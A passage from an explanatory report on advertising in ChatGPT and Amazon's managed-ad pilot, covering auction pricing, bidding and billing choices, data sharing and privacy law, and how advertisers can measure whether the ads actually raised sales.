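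These figures probably describe July better than December, since OpenAI has changed the system and gained many advertisers since then. With more ads to choose from, the system should find a good match more often. The gap between the two subjects is still useful to know. Questions about dog food or family hotels in Cancún have an obvious product to match. An advertiser whose product doesn't suit a particular kind of question, such as a bank that mainly wants people to remember its name, should expect looser matches.

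### How the system ranks the ads

Usually several ads are relevant, but ChatGPT shows only one ad unit below an answer. OpenAI says it chooses the ad based on factors including relevance and the advertisers' bids.

The pilot differs most from ordinary buying through Amazon DSP in how Amazon bids. On a travel website, Amazon DSP might bid a CPM of $8 for an unknown reader, $20 for one who had looked at hotels in Cancún the day before, and nothing for one who had just booked. In ChatGPT, Amazon's staff presumably set a maximum bid for the whole ad group in advance, and OpenAI's system applied it to every conversation it considered suitable. The staff could lower the bid if results were poor, but they couldn't choose to skip an individual user such as the Chicago parent.

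*Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's introduction for advertisers, described the selection method on 1 November as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In a second-price auction, the winner pays only as much as it needed to win. OpenAI had removed that description from the page by 17 November, so it no longer promises this pricing there. Its other guides still refer to an auction that sets the price of a click, so the method may not have changed.

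OpenAI has never published its formula. The simplest version of such an auction multiplies each bid by a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the highest result wins. Suppose the travel company is competing with one rival, a general booking site:

| | Travel company | Booking site |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum bid per click | $5 | $6 |
| Relevance | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score (bid × relevance) | 4.0 | 3.0 |

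The travel company wins despite bidding less because its ad suits the conversation better. If the user clicks, the company pays $3.75, the bid it would have needed to match the rival's score of 3.0 (3.0 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75).

In this kind of auction, an advertiser pays less per click when its ad is more relevant. If the company rewrote its ad and the ad's relevance rose to 0.9, it would pay 3.0 ÷ 0.9 = $3.33 for the same click. If the ad's relevance fell to 0.5 instead, its score would be 2.5, and the booking site would win and pay 2.5 ÷ 0.5 = $5.

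Raising its bid could make the travel company pay more than a click is worth. If it bid $8 instead of $5, it would still pay $3.75 as long as the booking site's bid stayed the same. But if the booking site raised its bid to $12, the site's score would be 6.0. The travel company would still win, with 6.4, but it would pay 6.0 ÷ 0.8 = $7.50 for a click worth $5. In a second-price auction, an advertiser does best to bid what a click is worth to it. If OpenAI has moved to a different pricing rule, that advice may no longer hold, and the company should watch its average cost per click more closely.

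The real auction must also compare advertisers that pay by the click with those that pay by the impression. Ad auctions usually do this by estimating how likely the user is to click. If the system estimates that 0.8% of users will click on the travel company's ad, a bid of $5 a click is worth 1,000 × 0.008 × $5 = $40 per thousand impressions, which beats a CPM bid of $25. OpenAI probably does something similar. An ad that people ignore would then lose auctions even with a high bid per click, because OpenAI would earn little from showing it.

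### Paying by the click or by the impression

Suppose a click costs $3.75, as in the auction above, and a thousand impressions cost $25. Paying by click and paying by impression then cost the company the same when the click-through rate is 25 ÷ (1,000 × 3.75), or about 0.67%.

| Click-through rate | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Cost per click at a $25 CPM | Cheaper way to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
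| 0.5% | 5 | $5.00 | By the click |
| 0.67% | 6.7 | $3.75 | No difference |
| 1% | 10 | $2.50 | By the impression |

The company won't know its click-through rate before it starts, and OpenAI's *Frequently asked questions* says there are no performance benchmarks yet for ChatGPT Ads, so a small test would help. At a $25 CPM, 10,000 impressions cost $250 and produce about 50 clicks at a rate of 0.5%, or about 100 at 1%. That difference is too large to be chance. A result of 60 or 70 clicks would be too close to the break-even point to be conclusive, and the company could then pay by the click to limit its risk.

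The test has to use a Views campaign because the objective also affects who sees the ad. The system aims to show ads in a Clicks campaign to people who are likely to click and ads in a Views campaign to a broad audience, so the click-through rate will probably be lower in a Views campaign. If a company measured a 1% rate in a Clicks campaign and then switched to Views to save money, the rate might drop to 0.5%, making each click cost twice as much as the company expected.

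### Bidding for bookings but paying for clicks

The travel company wants bookings, and some people who click are much more likely to book than others. In July, according to Search Engine Land, OpenAI added a type of campaign designed to find them. The advertiser chooses one action, such as a purchase or an enquiry, and states how much it is worth. The system then bids more for clicks that seem likely to lead to the action.

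Suppose the company bids $100 for a booking. If the system estimates that a user who clicks has a 5% chance of booking, a reasonable bid for the click is $100 × 0.05 = $5. For a user who is only curious about the weather in Cancún and has a 1% chance of booking, a reasonable bid is $1. OpenAI hasn't published the exact calculation, but its *Conversion-optimized Campaigns* confirms that the predicted chance of a conversion determines the bid.

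The company still pays for every click, whether or not anyone books. If clicks cost $3.75 and 5% of them lead to bookings, each booking costs $75. If the system's prediction is too high and only 2% do, each booking costs $187.50, well above the $100 bid. The company, not OpenAI, bears the cost of the wrong prediction. OpenAI's developer guide, *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, tells advertisers to treat the bid as guidance for the system, not as a price.

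The company can also choose to pay by the impression in these campaigns. OpenAI warns that choosing to pay by the click "will lower your conversions". But with impression billing, the system also aims for bookings by people who saw the ad and didn't click. Some of them might have booked anyway, so a higher conversion count doesn't necessarily mean more business.

Conversion-optimized campaigns need working conversion tracking and enough conversions for the system to learn from. A company that sells three holidays a week from its ads gives the system little data. It could optimize for enquiries instead, which are more frequent, but it might then get many people who ask questions and never book.

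Amazon hasn't said whether its testers can use this kind of bidding. Marketing Dive lists cost per result among the figures testers receive. Calculating that figure requires counting results, but the system doesn't necessarily use those counts to set bids.

### When a campaign goes wrong

Some campaigns barely run at all. In June, Digiday's *ChatGPT ad delivery struggles are testing advertiser patience* reported that some early advertisers had managed to spend less than a tenth of their $250,000 commitments. OpenAI has since expanded the service considerably, but it still warns that delivery can go up and down during the beta. The travel company can rule out a number of simpler causes before it blames OpenAI:

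| Cause of too few impressions | How it shows | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hasn't approved the ad | Ads Manager marks the ad "Not serving" and gives a reason | The advertiser can edit the ad, but OpenAI decides |
| The website blocks OpenAI's crawlers | OpenAI can't review the landing page | The advertiser's web team |
| The bid is too low | Ads Manager may show a warning on the ad group | The advertiser, or presumably Amazon's staff in the pilot |
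| The week's budget has run out | The ads stop while the campaign still says "active" | The advertiser, through Amazon in the pilot |
| The product feed is out of date | Fewer products are eligible for ads | Whoever uploads the feed |
| Few conversations match the ad | Everything looks normal, but impressions stay low | The advertiser or Amazon can broaden the hints; only OpenAI can change the matching |

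Testers in Amazon's pilot may not see the warnings in Ads Manager, so they have to rely on Amazon's staff to notice them. Asking for an explanation makes sense whenever a campaign spends less than, say, half its planned budget in a week.

Unsuitable conversations are harder to detect because advertisers can't read the conversations in which their ads appear. The travel company might notice many impressions but hardly any clicks, or visitors who leave its website within seconds, and sometimes a customer will send a screenshot. If the ad is appearing under questions about Mexican history, the company or Amazon's staff can write clearer hints, which may help. Some advertisers can also use Negative Phrases to keep their ads away from subjects that conflict with their brand rules. OpenAI doesn't offer this feature to everyone, and Amazon hasn't said whether the pilot includes it.

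If the ad appears beside a conversation about a death in the family, OpenAI's safeguards have failed and only OpenAI can correct them. The advertiser should pause its ads and report the case, through Amazon if it is in the pilot. In Ads Manager, it should make sure that more than one employee can do this, because OpenAI's *Troubleshooting Common Issues* warns that campaigns may keep running when an advertiser loses access to its account.

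Clicks without sales are easier to see, but advertisers often react too soon. If 2% of visitors normally book, there is a 36% chance that 50 clicks will bring no bookings. With 200 clicks, the chance is about 2%, so the company should look for a fault, starting with a test booking to check that the tracking works. If it does, the most likely causes are on the company's own website, such as a price that doesn't match the ad or a page that doesn't show the February dates. Amazon's staff can rewrite the ad to attract fewer people who are only browsing, and OpenAI can improve its predictions, but neither can lower the package's price or shorten the booking form.

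## Checking what data is used and who receives it

The parent in Chicago who asked ChatGPT for a warm week in February also told OpenAI their budget and that they have two small children. OpenAI uses these details to choose an ad but promises not to pass them to the travel company that paid for it. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has explained what personal data, if any, passes between them when a company buys an ad through Amazon.

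### One ad and four parties

The travel company gives Amazon its budget, pictures and prices. OpenAI receives the parent's question and records whether the parent sees or clicks the ad. The travel company later receives only totals for all users.

If the parent clicks, the company starts collecting its own data. OpenAI promises never to give advertisers a user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. But the parent's browser sends that number to the company's website, as it does to every site it opens. If the parent books, the company also gets a name, an email address and travel dates.

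OpenAI may receive information from advertisers, including what users bought, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). It might therefore learn that the parent paid $3,400 for a package on another company's website. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*, the policy doesn't specify which kinds of purchase data OpenAI receives or how advertisers send it.

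| Party | What it has | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| User | The answer, the ad and an explanation of why it appeared | Whether that explanation would mention data from Amazon |
| OpenAI | The conversation, the user's account and ad history, and any purchases that advertisers report | Whether Amazon sends it anything about individuals |
| Amazon | The advertiser's material and its own records of what people buy and watch | Whether it can link those records to ChatGPT users |
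| Advertiser | Campaign totals, plus whatever visitors do on its website | What Amazon's "insights" consist of |

### What OpenAI uses to choose an ad

Users can decide how much OpenAI's ad system draws on through a setting called ads personalization. On its help page, OpenAI lists these signals:

| Information | Personalization on | Personalization off |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Yes | Yes |
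| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Past chats and memory (facts ChatGPT keeps about a user) | Yes, unless the user switches this part off | No |
| Ads the user has clicked or hidden | Yes | No |

Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* adds the type of device to the basic signals.

The parent sees ads whether personalization is on or off, but the setting changes what data the system can use to choose them. If the parent opens a new chat and asks only where it is warm in February, the system can use little more than that question and the parent's location in the Chicago area when personalization is off. When it is on, the system may also use an earlier chat about the children and the fact that the parent hid a cruise ad, which makes the family package more likely to appear.

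The settings also show users which ads they have seen and which topics OpenAI has linked to them. They can delete both, although OpenAI may take up to 30 days to remove the data from its servers. Deleting ads data does not delete the chats, so a user who keeps personalization on may again see ads based on old conversations. To prevent that, the user has to switch off the use of past chats and memory, or delete the chats.

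According to *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a report from the advertising industry body NAI, the menu on each ad also lets a user report the ad or ask ChatGPT about it. OpenAI doesn't add which ads a user clicks or hides to ChatGPT's memory, but a conversation about an ad can come up in later chats if the user lets ChatGPT refer to past ones.

### Using a conversation without passing it on

OpenAI openly uses conversations to choose ads, but it promises not to disclose them to advertisers. Brinsa calls this the boundary between using what someone says and disclosing it. Similarly, an estate agent who hears that a client is moving to Denver might hand over a removal firm's leaflet without telling the firm about the move.

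OpenAI's promise to keep conversations from advertisers matters because people tell ChatGPT things they wouldn't want a bank or an employer to read. But it doesn't help someone who objects to their conversations being used for ads at all. A person who mentions being lonely may not want any company to profit from that, even if no advertiser finds out. OpenAI tries to address this concern by keeping ads away from sensitive conversations, which works only if the system recognizes them.

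There is also an exception when a user chooses to message a business through an ad. The business sees those messages, but not the rest of the chat. A user who has just told ChatGPT about a family problem should remember that anything they type into an advertiser's chat goes to the advertiser.

### What a click can reveal

Even if OpenAI keeps its promise, an advertiser can sometimes work out what a visitor was talking about. For example, the travel company could set up an ad group for couples expecting a baby, with the context hint "quiet beach trips before a first baby arrives" and an ad that links to a page no other ad uses.

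OpenAI's system should show this ad mainly to people whose conversations fit the hint. If 3% of the company's ordinary visitors are expecting a baby, compared with 70% of those who arrive through this ad (both figures are invented), one click raises the company's estimate of the chance that a visitor is expecting from 3% to 70%. If the visitor then enters an email address to get a price, the company can link a probable pregnancy to a named person.

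The visitor may not realize this, because users don't normally see the hint behind an ad. The ad could read "Quiet weeks by the sea in Mexico", with no mention of babies. With personalization on, the match might come from an earlier chat. OpenAI rules out ads near personal health conversations but doesn't say on its help page whether a chat about pregnancy last week can influence a holiday ad today.

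OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026) forbids advertisers from using OpenAI's reports in ways that identify people. Advertisers also need OpenAI's written permission to use data collected through the ads to build audience profiles relating to ChatGPT's users. StackAdapt, which offers to show further ads to people who have seen one in ChatGPT, presumably has this permission.

OpenAI can't see the travel company's customer database, though, so it would struggle to notice a breach. The company can reduce the risk itself by sending several ad groups to the same page and keeping the ad group's name out of customer records. It would learn less about which ads bring bookings, but that seems worth accepting for a subject like pregnancy.

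Amazon might also learn something from the click. Many companies that use Amazon DSP have Amazon's tracking code on their websites. If the page for expectant couples had that code, Amazon could record the visit and perhaps recognize the visitor as one of its customers, without receiving anything from OpenAI. A tester's web team can check which pages have the code without asking Amazon.

### How OpenAI matches customer lists

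Advertisers can also send OpenAI personal data before anyone sees an ad. A custom audience is a group of ChatGPT users that OpenAI creates from an advertiser's list of customers or potential customers. According to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, the list can contain email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising IDs of Android phones.

The advertiser can first turn the email addresses and phone numbers into hashes. A hash is a string of characters calculated from the original, and the same address always produces the same string. To find the advertiser's customers among its own users, OpenAI can hash its users' addresses and look for matches. Hashing makes the list less useful to a thief, but OpenAI can still identify customers who use the same address for ChatGPT.

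OpenAI usually deletes the uploaded file within 24 hours, but the advertiser can go on using the audience. Ads Manager doesn't show which individuals matched. The advertiser can do three things with the group:

- Show the campaign only to its members.
- Keep the campaign away from them, for example because they have just booked.
- Multiply its maximum bid for them by anything from 0.1 to 10. With a maximum of $5 a click, a multiplier of 2 lets the travel company bid up to $10 for a past customer.

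Only the second use allows small audiences. The others require at least 25,000 matched users, and OpenAI recommends 100,000. Suppose the travel company uploads 60,000 past customers and OpenAI matches 27,000 of them. The company can target a campaign at that group. But if it excludes the 5,000 who booked last month, only 22,000 remain, and the campaign no longer qualifies.

This minimum fits OpenAI's February promise to prevent narrow targeting. But it may be weaker than it looks, because in its instructions OpenAI applies the minimum to the list after exclusions and doesn't mention the effect of choosing a location. If one in a thousand of those 27,000 customers lives in one town, a campaign limited to that town could reach only 27 people. OpenAI may have a further check that it hasn't described.

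OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, requires advertisers to draw the lists they upload from their own data, not from a data broker. The terms also bar information about health, religion, financial distress and other sensitive matters. The addendum on processing personal data (OpenAI, 2026) extends this ban to the names of audiences, so calling a list "customers in debt" would break the rules even if the file held only email addresses.

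The data company LiveRamp can act as a go-between for advertisers and OpenAI. Its executive Travis Clinger announced a connection to ChatGPT Ads on 10 June, and his *Unlocking better performance optimization and measurement for marketers in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a way to measure results. According to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads get its first conversion API partner in LiveRamp*, an advertiser sends LiveRamp the product, price and date of each purchase. LiveRamp adds the buyer's hashed email address and forwards the record to OpenAI, which decides how to match it.

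LiveRamp also has its own substitute for email addresses, an encrypted token called RampID. PPC Land's *LiveRamp CAPI Hub now connects ChatGPT ads* describes RampIDs as part of the connection, but Digiday reported that RampID support would come later. An advertiser that wants to know which identifier leaves its systems should therefore ask LiveRamp.

Data that an advertiser sends to measure sales can also be used to target ads. OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026) allow OpenAI to use purchase records to create custom audiences for the advertiser and to develop and improve its own products. A company that told its customers it would share their purchases "for measurement" may need to change its privacy notice.

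These tools also seem inconsistent with OpenAI's help page, where the company tells users that it chooses ads using information that stays within ChatGPT, since a customer list comes from outside. The page does mention advertisers' "targeting selections", but few users would guess that this could include a list with their email address on it. The controls on that page also don't let users see which advertisers have uploaded such a list.

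### What Amazon may be adding

All of this applies to ChatGPT Ads in general. For the Amazon pilot, the main clue is Katrin Koenig's statement about Delta Vacations' use of "deep consumer insights". She credited this to the collaboration with Amazon Ads and ChatGPT Ads, but didn't say whose data the insights come from. They could come from Amazon's records of shopping, browsing and streaming, Delta's records of past travellers, or a survey.

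In the least intrusive case, Amazon's staff would use its data only to help them write context hints. For example, they might notice that families who buy children's swimwear in January often buy suitcases the same week, and write a hint about winter holidays with small children. OpenAI would receive the hint but no data about any shopper. The privacy risk would be about the same as with ordinary market research.

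Amazon could also use its data to choose targeting settings. If suitcase sales were unusually high in Minneapolis and Denver, its staff could limit the campaign to those cities. OpenAI would still learn nothing about individuals, but the settings could affect who gets an offer. For example, if the staff picked postal codes where people spend a lot, residents of poorer neighbourhoods might never see a discount.

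Matching customer lists would be a much bigger step. Amazon could hash the email addresses of people who recently bought suitcases and send them to OpenAI, which would find those people among ChatGPT's users. OpenAI would then hold a fact about each of them that came from their shopping rather than their conversations. Combining the two could reveal sensitive information. For example, if someone bought a suitcase and asked ChatGPT about divorce lawyers, OpenAI could guess that they were leaving their spouse.

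OpenAI's standard terms would make this difficult if the travel company uploaded the list. A service provider may help with the matching but can't supply or add to the data, so a list of Amazon's customers would break the rule. If Amazon uploaded the list under its own name, it could argue that the data was its own. Any separate written agreement would also override OpenAI's advertising terms, and a company of Amazon's size has very likely negotiated one.

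Amazon's staff almost certainly use its data when they give advice, since advice is a large part of a managed service. This use alone could make Koenig's statement true. Public information neither shows nor rules out that Amazon sends OpenAI records about individuals.

It is also unclear which terms govern the data going to Amazon. OpenAI's standard terms let an intermediary pass an advertiser the results of its own campaign but not use those results to build profiles of ChatGPT's users. If those terms bind Amazon, it can't add "saw a Mexico ad in ChatGPT" to a shopper's profile. If a private contract replaces them, only Amazon and OpenAI know what Amazon may do with the data.

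### Which laws apply

The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies, so state laws matter most for the pilot. In its addendum, OpenAI lists 20 states with comprehensive consumer privacy laws, including California, Texas, Florida and Virginia. These laws generally let people opt out of targeted advertising, which means ads chosen based on their activity on other companies' websites and apps.

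Ads that draw only on someone's conversations with ChatGPT usually fall outside that definition, because OpenAI collected the data itself. Hints that Amazon's staff write using general shopping trends usually fall outside it too. Targeting ads with a matched list of Amazon's suitcase buyers would probably fall within it, because the data comes from Amazon and the ad appears on OpenAI's service. So whether users have a legal right to opt out depends largely on how the pilot handles data.

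The right also depends on where the user lives. Suppose the Chicago parent asks the travel company not to use their data for targeted ads, and the company passes a booking to OpenAI with a marker that records this choice. OpenAI promises to handle marked data only as the advertiser instructs, but the promise covers people in parts of Europe and in listed states, which include neighboring Indiana but not Illinois. The Chicago parent would have to rely on the travel company's own policy or on the setting in ChatGPT.

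OpenAI also promises to act only on the advertiser's instructions when it compares a customer list with its users. Opt-outs still matter despite this promise. California's privacy regulations include a similar example, in which a clothing company gives a social network its customers' email addresses. If the network uses the addresses to find those customers and show them ads, it doesn't count as a service provider. A travel company with Californian customers should therefore remove anyone who has opted out before uploading its list.

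Users can easily mistake OpenAI's "Marketing Privacy" setting for the one that controls ads in ChatGPT. To promote its own products elsewhere, OpenAI shares cookie IDs, IP addresses and hashed email addresses, but not conversations, with social networks and large advertising platforms. US users can opt out of this sharing under "Marketing Privacy", and OpenAI also accepts Global Privacy Control, a signal that some browsers send to every website. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors companies' policies, considers this kind of sharing likely to trigger California's opt-out rules. Opting out doesn't turn off ads personalization, which has its own switch.

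Europe has stricter rules, and OpenAI has so far done less with data there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced in August that the ads would launch in 31 countries. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) requires a user's consent before the company personalizes ads. Without consent, the company can show generic ads based on the current chat, location, time of day and device. Its legal ground for these ads is "legitimate interests", which doesn't require consent but lets users object.

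OpenAI says on its help page that personalized ads aren't initially available in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It advises advertisers to avoid custom audiences there for now. If Amazon extended the pilot to Germany on these terms, it could still offer advice and choose locations, but it would have to wait to match lists.

### What regulators have done so far

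The first official objection came on 22 January 2026, before the ads began, when the US senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), he argued that OpenAI must not use intimate conversations to inform advertising. He asked for answers by 12 February, including how OpenAI would keep ads out of conversations about health. OpenAI began its test three days before that deadline and chose ads partly by the topic of the conversation. It had addressed the senator's concern about disclosure, but not his objection to using intimate conversations for advertising.

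Researchers at the Spanish institute IMDEA found that six of nine AI chatbots passed chat titles or links to outside tracking services. A title such as "Holiday before the baby arrives" reveals the subject even if nobody else can open the chat. *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rejecting cookies left about 81% of the outside services active, and that Spain's data protection agency sought a review at EU level. The study concerns tracking on chatbots' websites and isn't evidence that OpenAI's ad system leaks conversations, but it does show why a promise about advertisers isn't enough, since outside tracking services may also receive chat data.

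The EU may also require some of the targeting to be made public. It has classified ChatGPT as a large search engine because of its 159 million users there, according to Pavlo Doroshenko of the Ukrainian technology site Gagadget. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large search engines that carry ads must keep a public archive showing each ad, who paid for it and whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups. The archive wouldn't cover Amazon's US pilot, but it could show how advertisers use the same tools in Europe.

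As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have ruled on how OpenAI uses data for ads, or to have opened a public case about the Amazon pilot. This doesn't imply approval, since the pilot is small and less than three months old.

### Questions for Amazon and OpenAI

An advertiser can ask for written answers before it signs, and a regulator can demand the contract itself. These questions are for Amazon:

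- Does any data about individual shoppers or viewers leave Amazon for this pilot, even as hashes or tokens?
- If so, does Amazon first remove people who have opted out of targeted advertising, and in which states?
- Which of the advertiser's own customer data does Amazon need, and can the campaign run without it?
- Can Amazon's tracking code on the advertiser's website recognize people who arrive from ChatGPT, and does Amazon add those visits to their profiles?

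OpenAI should answer these:

- Do the standard advertising terms bind Amazon, or does a separate agreement change the rules on customer lists and reports?
- Does the minimum of 25,000 people still apply after an advertiser has narrowed a campaign by location?
- Can past chats about health or other sensitive subjects influence ads in later conversations?
- Will "About this ad" tell users when an advertiser's list, or data from Amazon, helped to select them?

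Both companies should say how long they keep any data they exchange, what happens to it when the pilot ends, and whether an independent auditor has checked their answers.

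## Measuring whether the ads worked

The campaign totals that Marketing Dive describes would show the invented travel company what it paid in Amazon's pilot and how many people clicked, but not whether the ads increased the number of holidays it sold.

### What the pilot's report leaves open

OpenAI explains the reports in its own Ads Manager in some detail, mainly on a help page called *Measure Results*. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has published a similar explanation for the pilot.

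| | Ads Manager | Amazon's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Impressions, clicks, CPM, CPC | Yes | Yes |
| Cost per result | Yes, for actions the advertiser defines | Yes, but Amazon hasn't said what counts as a result |
| Attribution window | 7, 14 or 30 days after a click, and optionally 1 day after an impression | Not stated |
| Viewability standard | None published | Not stated |
| Invalid clicks | OpenAI charges only for valid clicks | Not stated |
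| Data export | Spreadsheet files, with daily figures if wanted | Not stated |

The attribution window is the time after a click during which a booking still counts. Suppose the travel company spends $100,000, and 160 people book within 7 days of clicking and 267 within 30 days. The same campaign then has a cost per result of $625 with the 7-day window and about $375 with the 30-day window. Families can take weeks to choose a holiday, so a tester needs to know the window before comparing ChatGPT with its other advertising.

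Viewability measures whether an ad appeared on the user's screen. For web banners, a common standard requires half of the ad to be visible for at least one second. A user who reads the first lines of a long answer and closes the app may never reach an ad at the bottom. OpenAI defines impressions as the number of times it showed an ad, but doesn't say how much of the ad has to be visible. This matters most to advertisers that pay by the impression.

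No one outside OpenAI checked these numbers in the summer. Improvado (2026), which sells marketing-reporting software, reviewed OpenAI's help pages on 25 August and found no independent verification and no figure for how many different people saw an ad. This may change, as OpenAI's advertising chief called outside measurement "a natural evolution" in Digiday's *OpenAI ads boss David Dugan on third-party measurement*.

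Invalid clicks include those made by bots and, usually, accidental double taps. If Amazon's report counts them, the cost per click will look lower than it is. A tester that can export daily figures can compare them with its own daily bookings, which it can't do with a single total at the end of the month.

### How OpenAI records a booking

To count bookings, OpenAI has to connect an order on the travel company's website with an earlier click in ChatGPT. It has offered two tools for this since 5 May. The Pixel is code that runs in the visitor's browser. The Conversions API lets the company's server send the same information straight to OpenAI.

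Suppose the Chicago parent clicks the ad on a Monday. The link's web address ends with a code identifying the click, and the Pixel copies this code into a cookie, a small file the browser keeps for 30 days. The parent looks at two hotels and leaves. On Saturday they type the company's address into the same browser and book. The Pixel then reports a $3,400 order with Monday's code. OpenAI checks that the campaign counts orders and that this one came within the attribution window, then credits the order to the ad.

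If the parent clicks on a phone and books on a laptop, the laptop has no cookie. OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement* describes two ways around this. The Pixel can hash contact details that the parent types into the booking form, and OpenAI can use the hash to look for a match. If it finds none, OpenAI may use patterns in other bookings to estimate how many of the unmatched ones came from ads. The reported total can include these estimates, but OpenAI hasn't said how much of the total they make up (PPC Land, 2026).

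The Conversions API still works when a browser blocks the Pixel, but the company has to save the click code itself. A company that uses both tools must also give each booking the same ID in both so that OpenAI can discard the duplicate, which it may otherwise count as a second booking.

Mistakes in the settings can also hide bookings. If the campaign counts one type of event and the website sends another, Ads Manager shows zero bookings. OpenAI doesn't add the missed bookings even after the company corrects the setting, so it's worth making a test booking before the launch.

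Even with everything set up properly, the newest figures look worse than they will later, because Ads Manager normally lists a booking under the date of the click. If a family clicks on 5 January and books on 30 January, the booking counts towards the results for 5 January. The company should wait a few weeks before deciding that a new ad has failed.

Ads Manager can also count people who saw an ad, didn't click, and booked within a day. OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about whether the main conversions total includes these bookings. *Measurement Pixel*, a guide for developers, says it doesn't, but *Measure Results* says it does if the advertiser has chosen the one-day option. PPC Land reported in August that the total excluded them, so the developers' guide may be out of date. An advertiser can check by switching the option off and seeing whether the total falls.

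It isn't public whether Amazon's service uses the Pixel or the Conversions API. Amazon reports a cost per result, so someone must be counting results, but Amazon could do this with its own tracking code. A "result" could also be just a visit to a particular page. A tester should ask what counts as a result and how it is tracked, especially if it plans to install OpenAI's Pixel next to Amazon's code, because both systems might record the same booking and the company would then count it twice.

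### Why credit isn't cause

Suppose two parents click the ad and book the same package. One had never heard of the company. The other had travelled with it twice, had already picked the hotel, and was only asking ChatGPT whether the sea is warm enough for children in February. The ad just gave the second parent a quicker way to reach the website. OpenAI would credit the ad with both bookings, although the ad caused only one. Incrementality, the share of conversions that would not have happened without the ad, is 50% here.

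Any online ad can get credit for a sale that would have happened without it, but this problem may be worse than usual in ChatGPT. OpenAI's system looks for people who are describing something they want, and many of them would buy it anyway. Some have already chosen where to buy it. Conversion-optimized bidding can add to the problem because it favours users who seem likely to buy. For a hotel, returning customers who have already decided to stay there are among the most likely to book.

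Researchers had the same problem long before chatbots. People who are more active online on a given day see more ads and also buy more, so simply comparing those who saw an ad with those who didn't makes the ad look more effective than it was. *Straight to the Product* (2026), a study of shoppers who ask an AI first, cites a paper on how these "correlated online behaviors" lead to overestimates of what ads achieve.

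Ads can also get too little credit. A parent might see the travel company's ad, ignore it, then search for the company's name on Google ten days later and book. Google's report would count the booking and OpenAI's would not. Hila Gil-Dotan is the marketing chief of Natural Intelligence, which owns the financial comparison site BestMoney and advertises heavily in ChatGPT. She says searches for a brand's name often get the credit for what AI did (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*). She advises measuring "lift, not last click", where lift means the extra sales that the ads cause.

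### Comparing regions with and without ads

The travel company can estimate lift by advertising in some places and not in others. It could sort cities into pairs with similar past bookings and toss a coin to decide which city in each pair gets the ads. Ads Manager's location settings allow this, and TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Geo Exclusions, and Bulk API to ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that since July advertisers can also use them to exclude regions. Prices and all other advertising should stay the same in both groups.

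The company then uses its own records to count all its bookings by the customer's home city. The count includes bookings by the parent who switched from phone to laptop and the one who searched on Google ten days later, so the result doesn't depend on the Pixel.

Suppose the company spends $100,000. At $3.75 a click, the price in the earlier auction example, it gets about 26,700 clicks. If 1% of them lead to bookings, the platform credits the ads with 267 bookings at $375 each. The company's own records look like this:

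| | Bookings before | Bookings during the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions with ads | 2,000 | 2,200 | +200 |
| Matched regions without ads | 2,000 | 2,100 | +100 |

Bookings rose by 100 even where nobody saw the ads, perhaps because January was unusually cold. The ads therefore added about 200 − 100 = 100 bookings, at $1,000 each. If that estimate is right, at least 167 of the 267 credited bookings would have happened anyway.

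With a profit of $250 a booking, as in the bidding example, the campaign loses money by either figure. A company that makes $600 a booking would gain $225 on each one by the platform's figure, so it should spend more. But the test shows that it would lose $400 on each booking the ads added.

The estimate of 100 is very uncertain. If customers book independently, a count of 2,000 typically varies by about its square root, or 45, through chance. The estimate combines four such counts, so its typical error is √(2,000 + 2,200 + 2,000 + 2,100), or about 91. The usual 95% range extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly −80 to 280 added bookings. The ads may have added no bookings, or all 267 that the platform credited to them.

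If the ads had no effect, chance would still produce a gap of 100 or more in their favour about one time in seven. The real uncertainty is larger because bookings aren't independent, since a snowstorm or a rival's sale affects a whole city at once.

To have a good chance of detecting a 5% increase, the company would need a bigger test, with around 13,000 bookings in each group before the campaign and more than six times the advertising budget. It would be cheaper to spend the same $100,000 in fewer cities. If each group started with 500 bookings instead of 2,000 and the ads again added 100, the range would be about 10 to 190, which excludes zero. This works only if OpenAI can find enough suitable conversations in those cities.

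Some ads will also affect people in the comparison group. A parent from a city without ads may see one while visiting a city with them, or hear about the offer from a sister who lives there. Thrad, an advertising company, recommends involving someone who can assess this spillover, how well the regions match, and whether the test is large enough. Working out the required size before the test matters because a company that does so only after seeing the result will be tempted to accept whatever it finds.

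Google can also withhold ads from a random group of users and compare their purchases with everyone else's, which usually gives a more precise answer than a regional test. Improvado found no incrementality measure in OpenAI's Ads Manager in August, but OpenAI's *Set up Measurement Partner Integrations* lists outside companies that connect to ChatGPT Ads, and some of them measure incrementality. Several of them need a key from the advertiser's Ads Manager account, which a tester buying through Amazon may not have.

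A company in the pilot would need Amazon's cooperation for a regional test too, since Amazon hasn't said whether it can confine a campaign to certain cities. If Amazon also runs the company's television and display ads, its staff must not change those ads during the test. Extra television advertising in the cities with ChatGPT ads would make the ChatGPT ads look more effective than they were.

### OpenAI's success stories

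OpenAI has published two examples of good results. In its August announcement of the $1 billion run rate, it said one online retailer had a threefold return on ad spend over 28 days. It also said a technology partner had reported that more than 80% of visits from its ads came from new customers. OpenAI named neither company. It sells the ads and chose the examples from tens of thousands of advertisers, so they are best read as evidence that good results are possible.

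A threefold return means $3 of sales for every $1 of advertising, and whether that is profitable depends on the advertiser's margin. The travel company makes $250 on a $3,400 package, so $3 of sales would bring it about 22 cents. A software company that keeps most of its sales as profit would make more than it spent on the ads. OpenAI didn't say how many of the sales would have happened without the ads.

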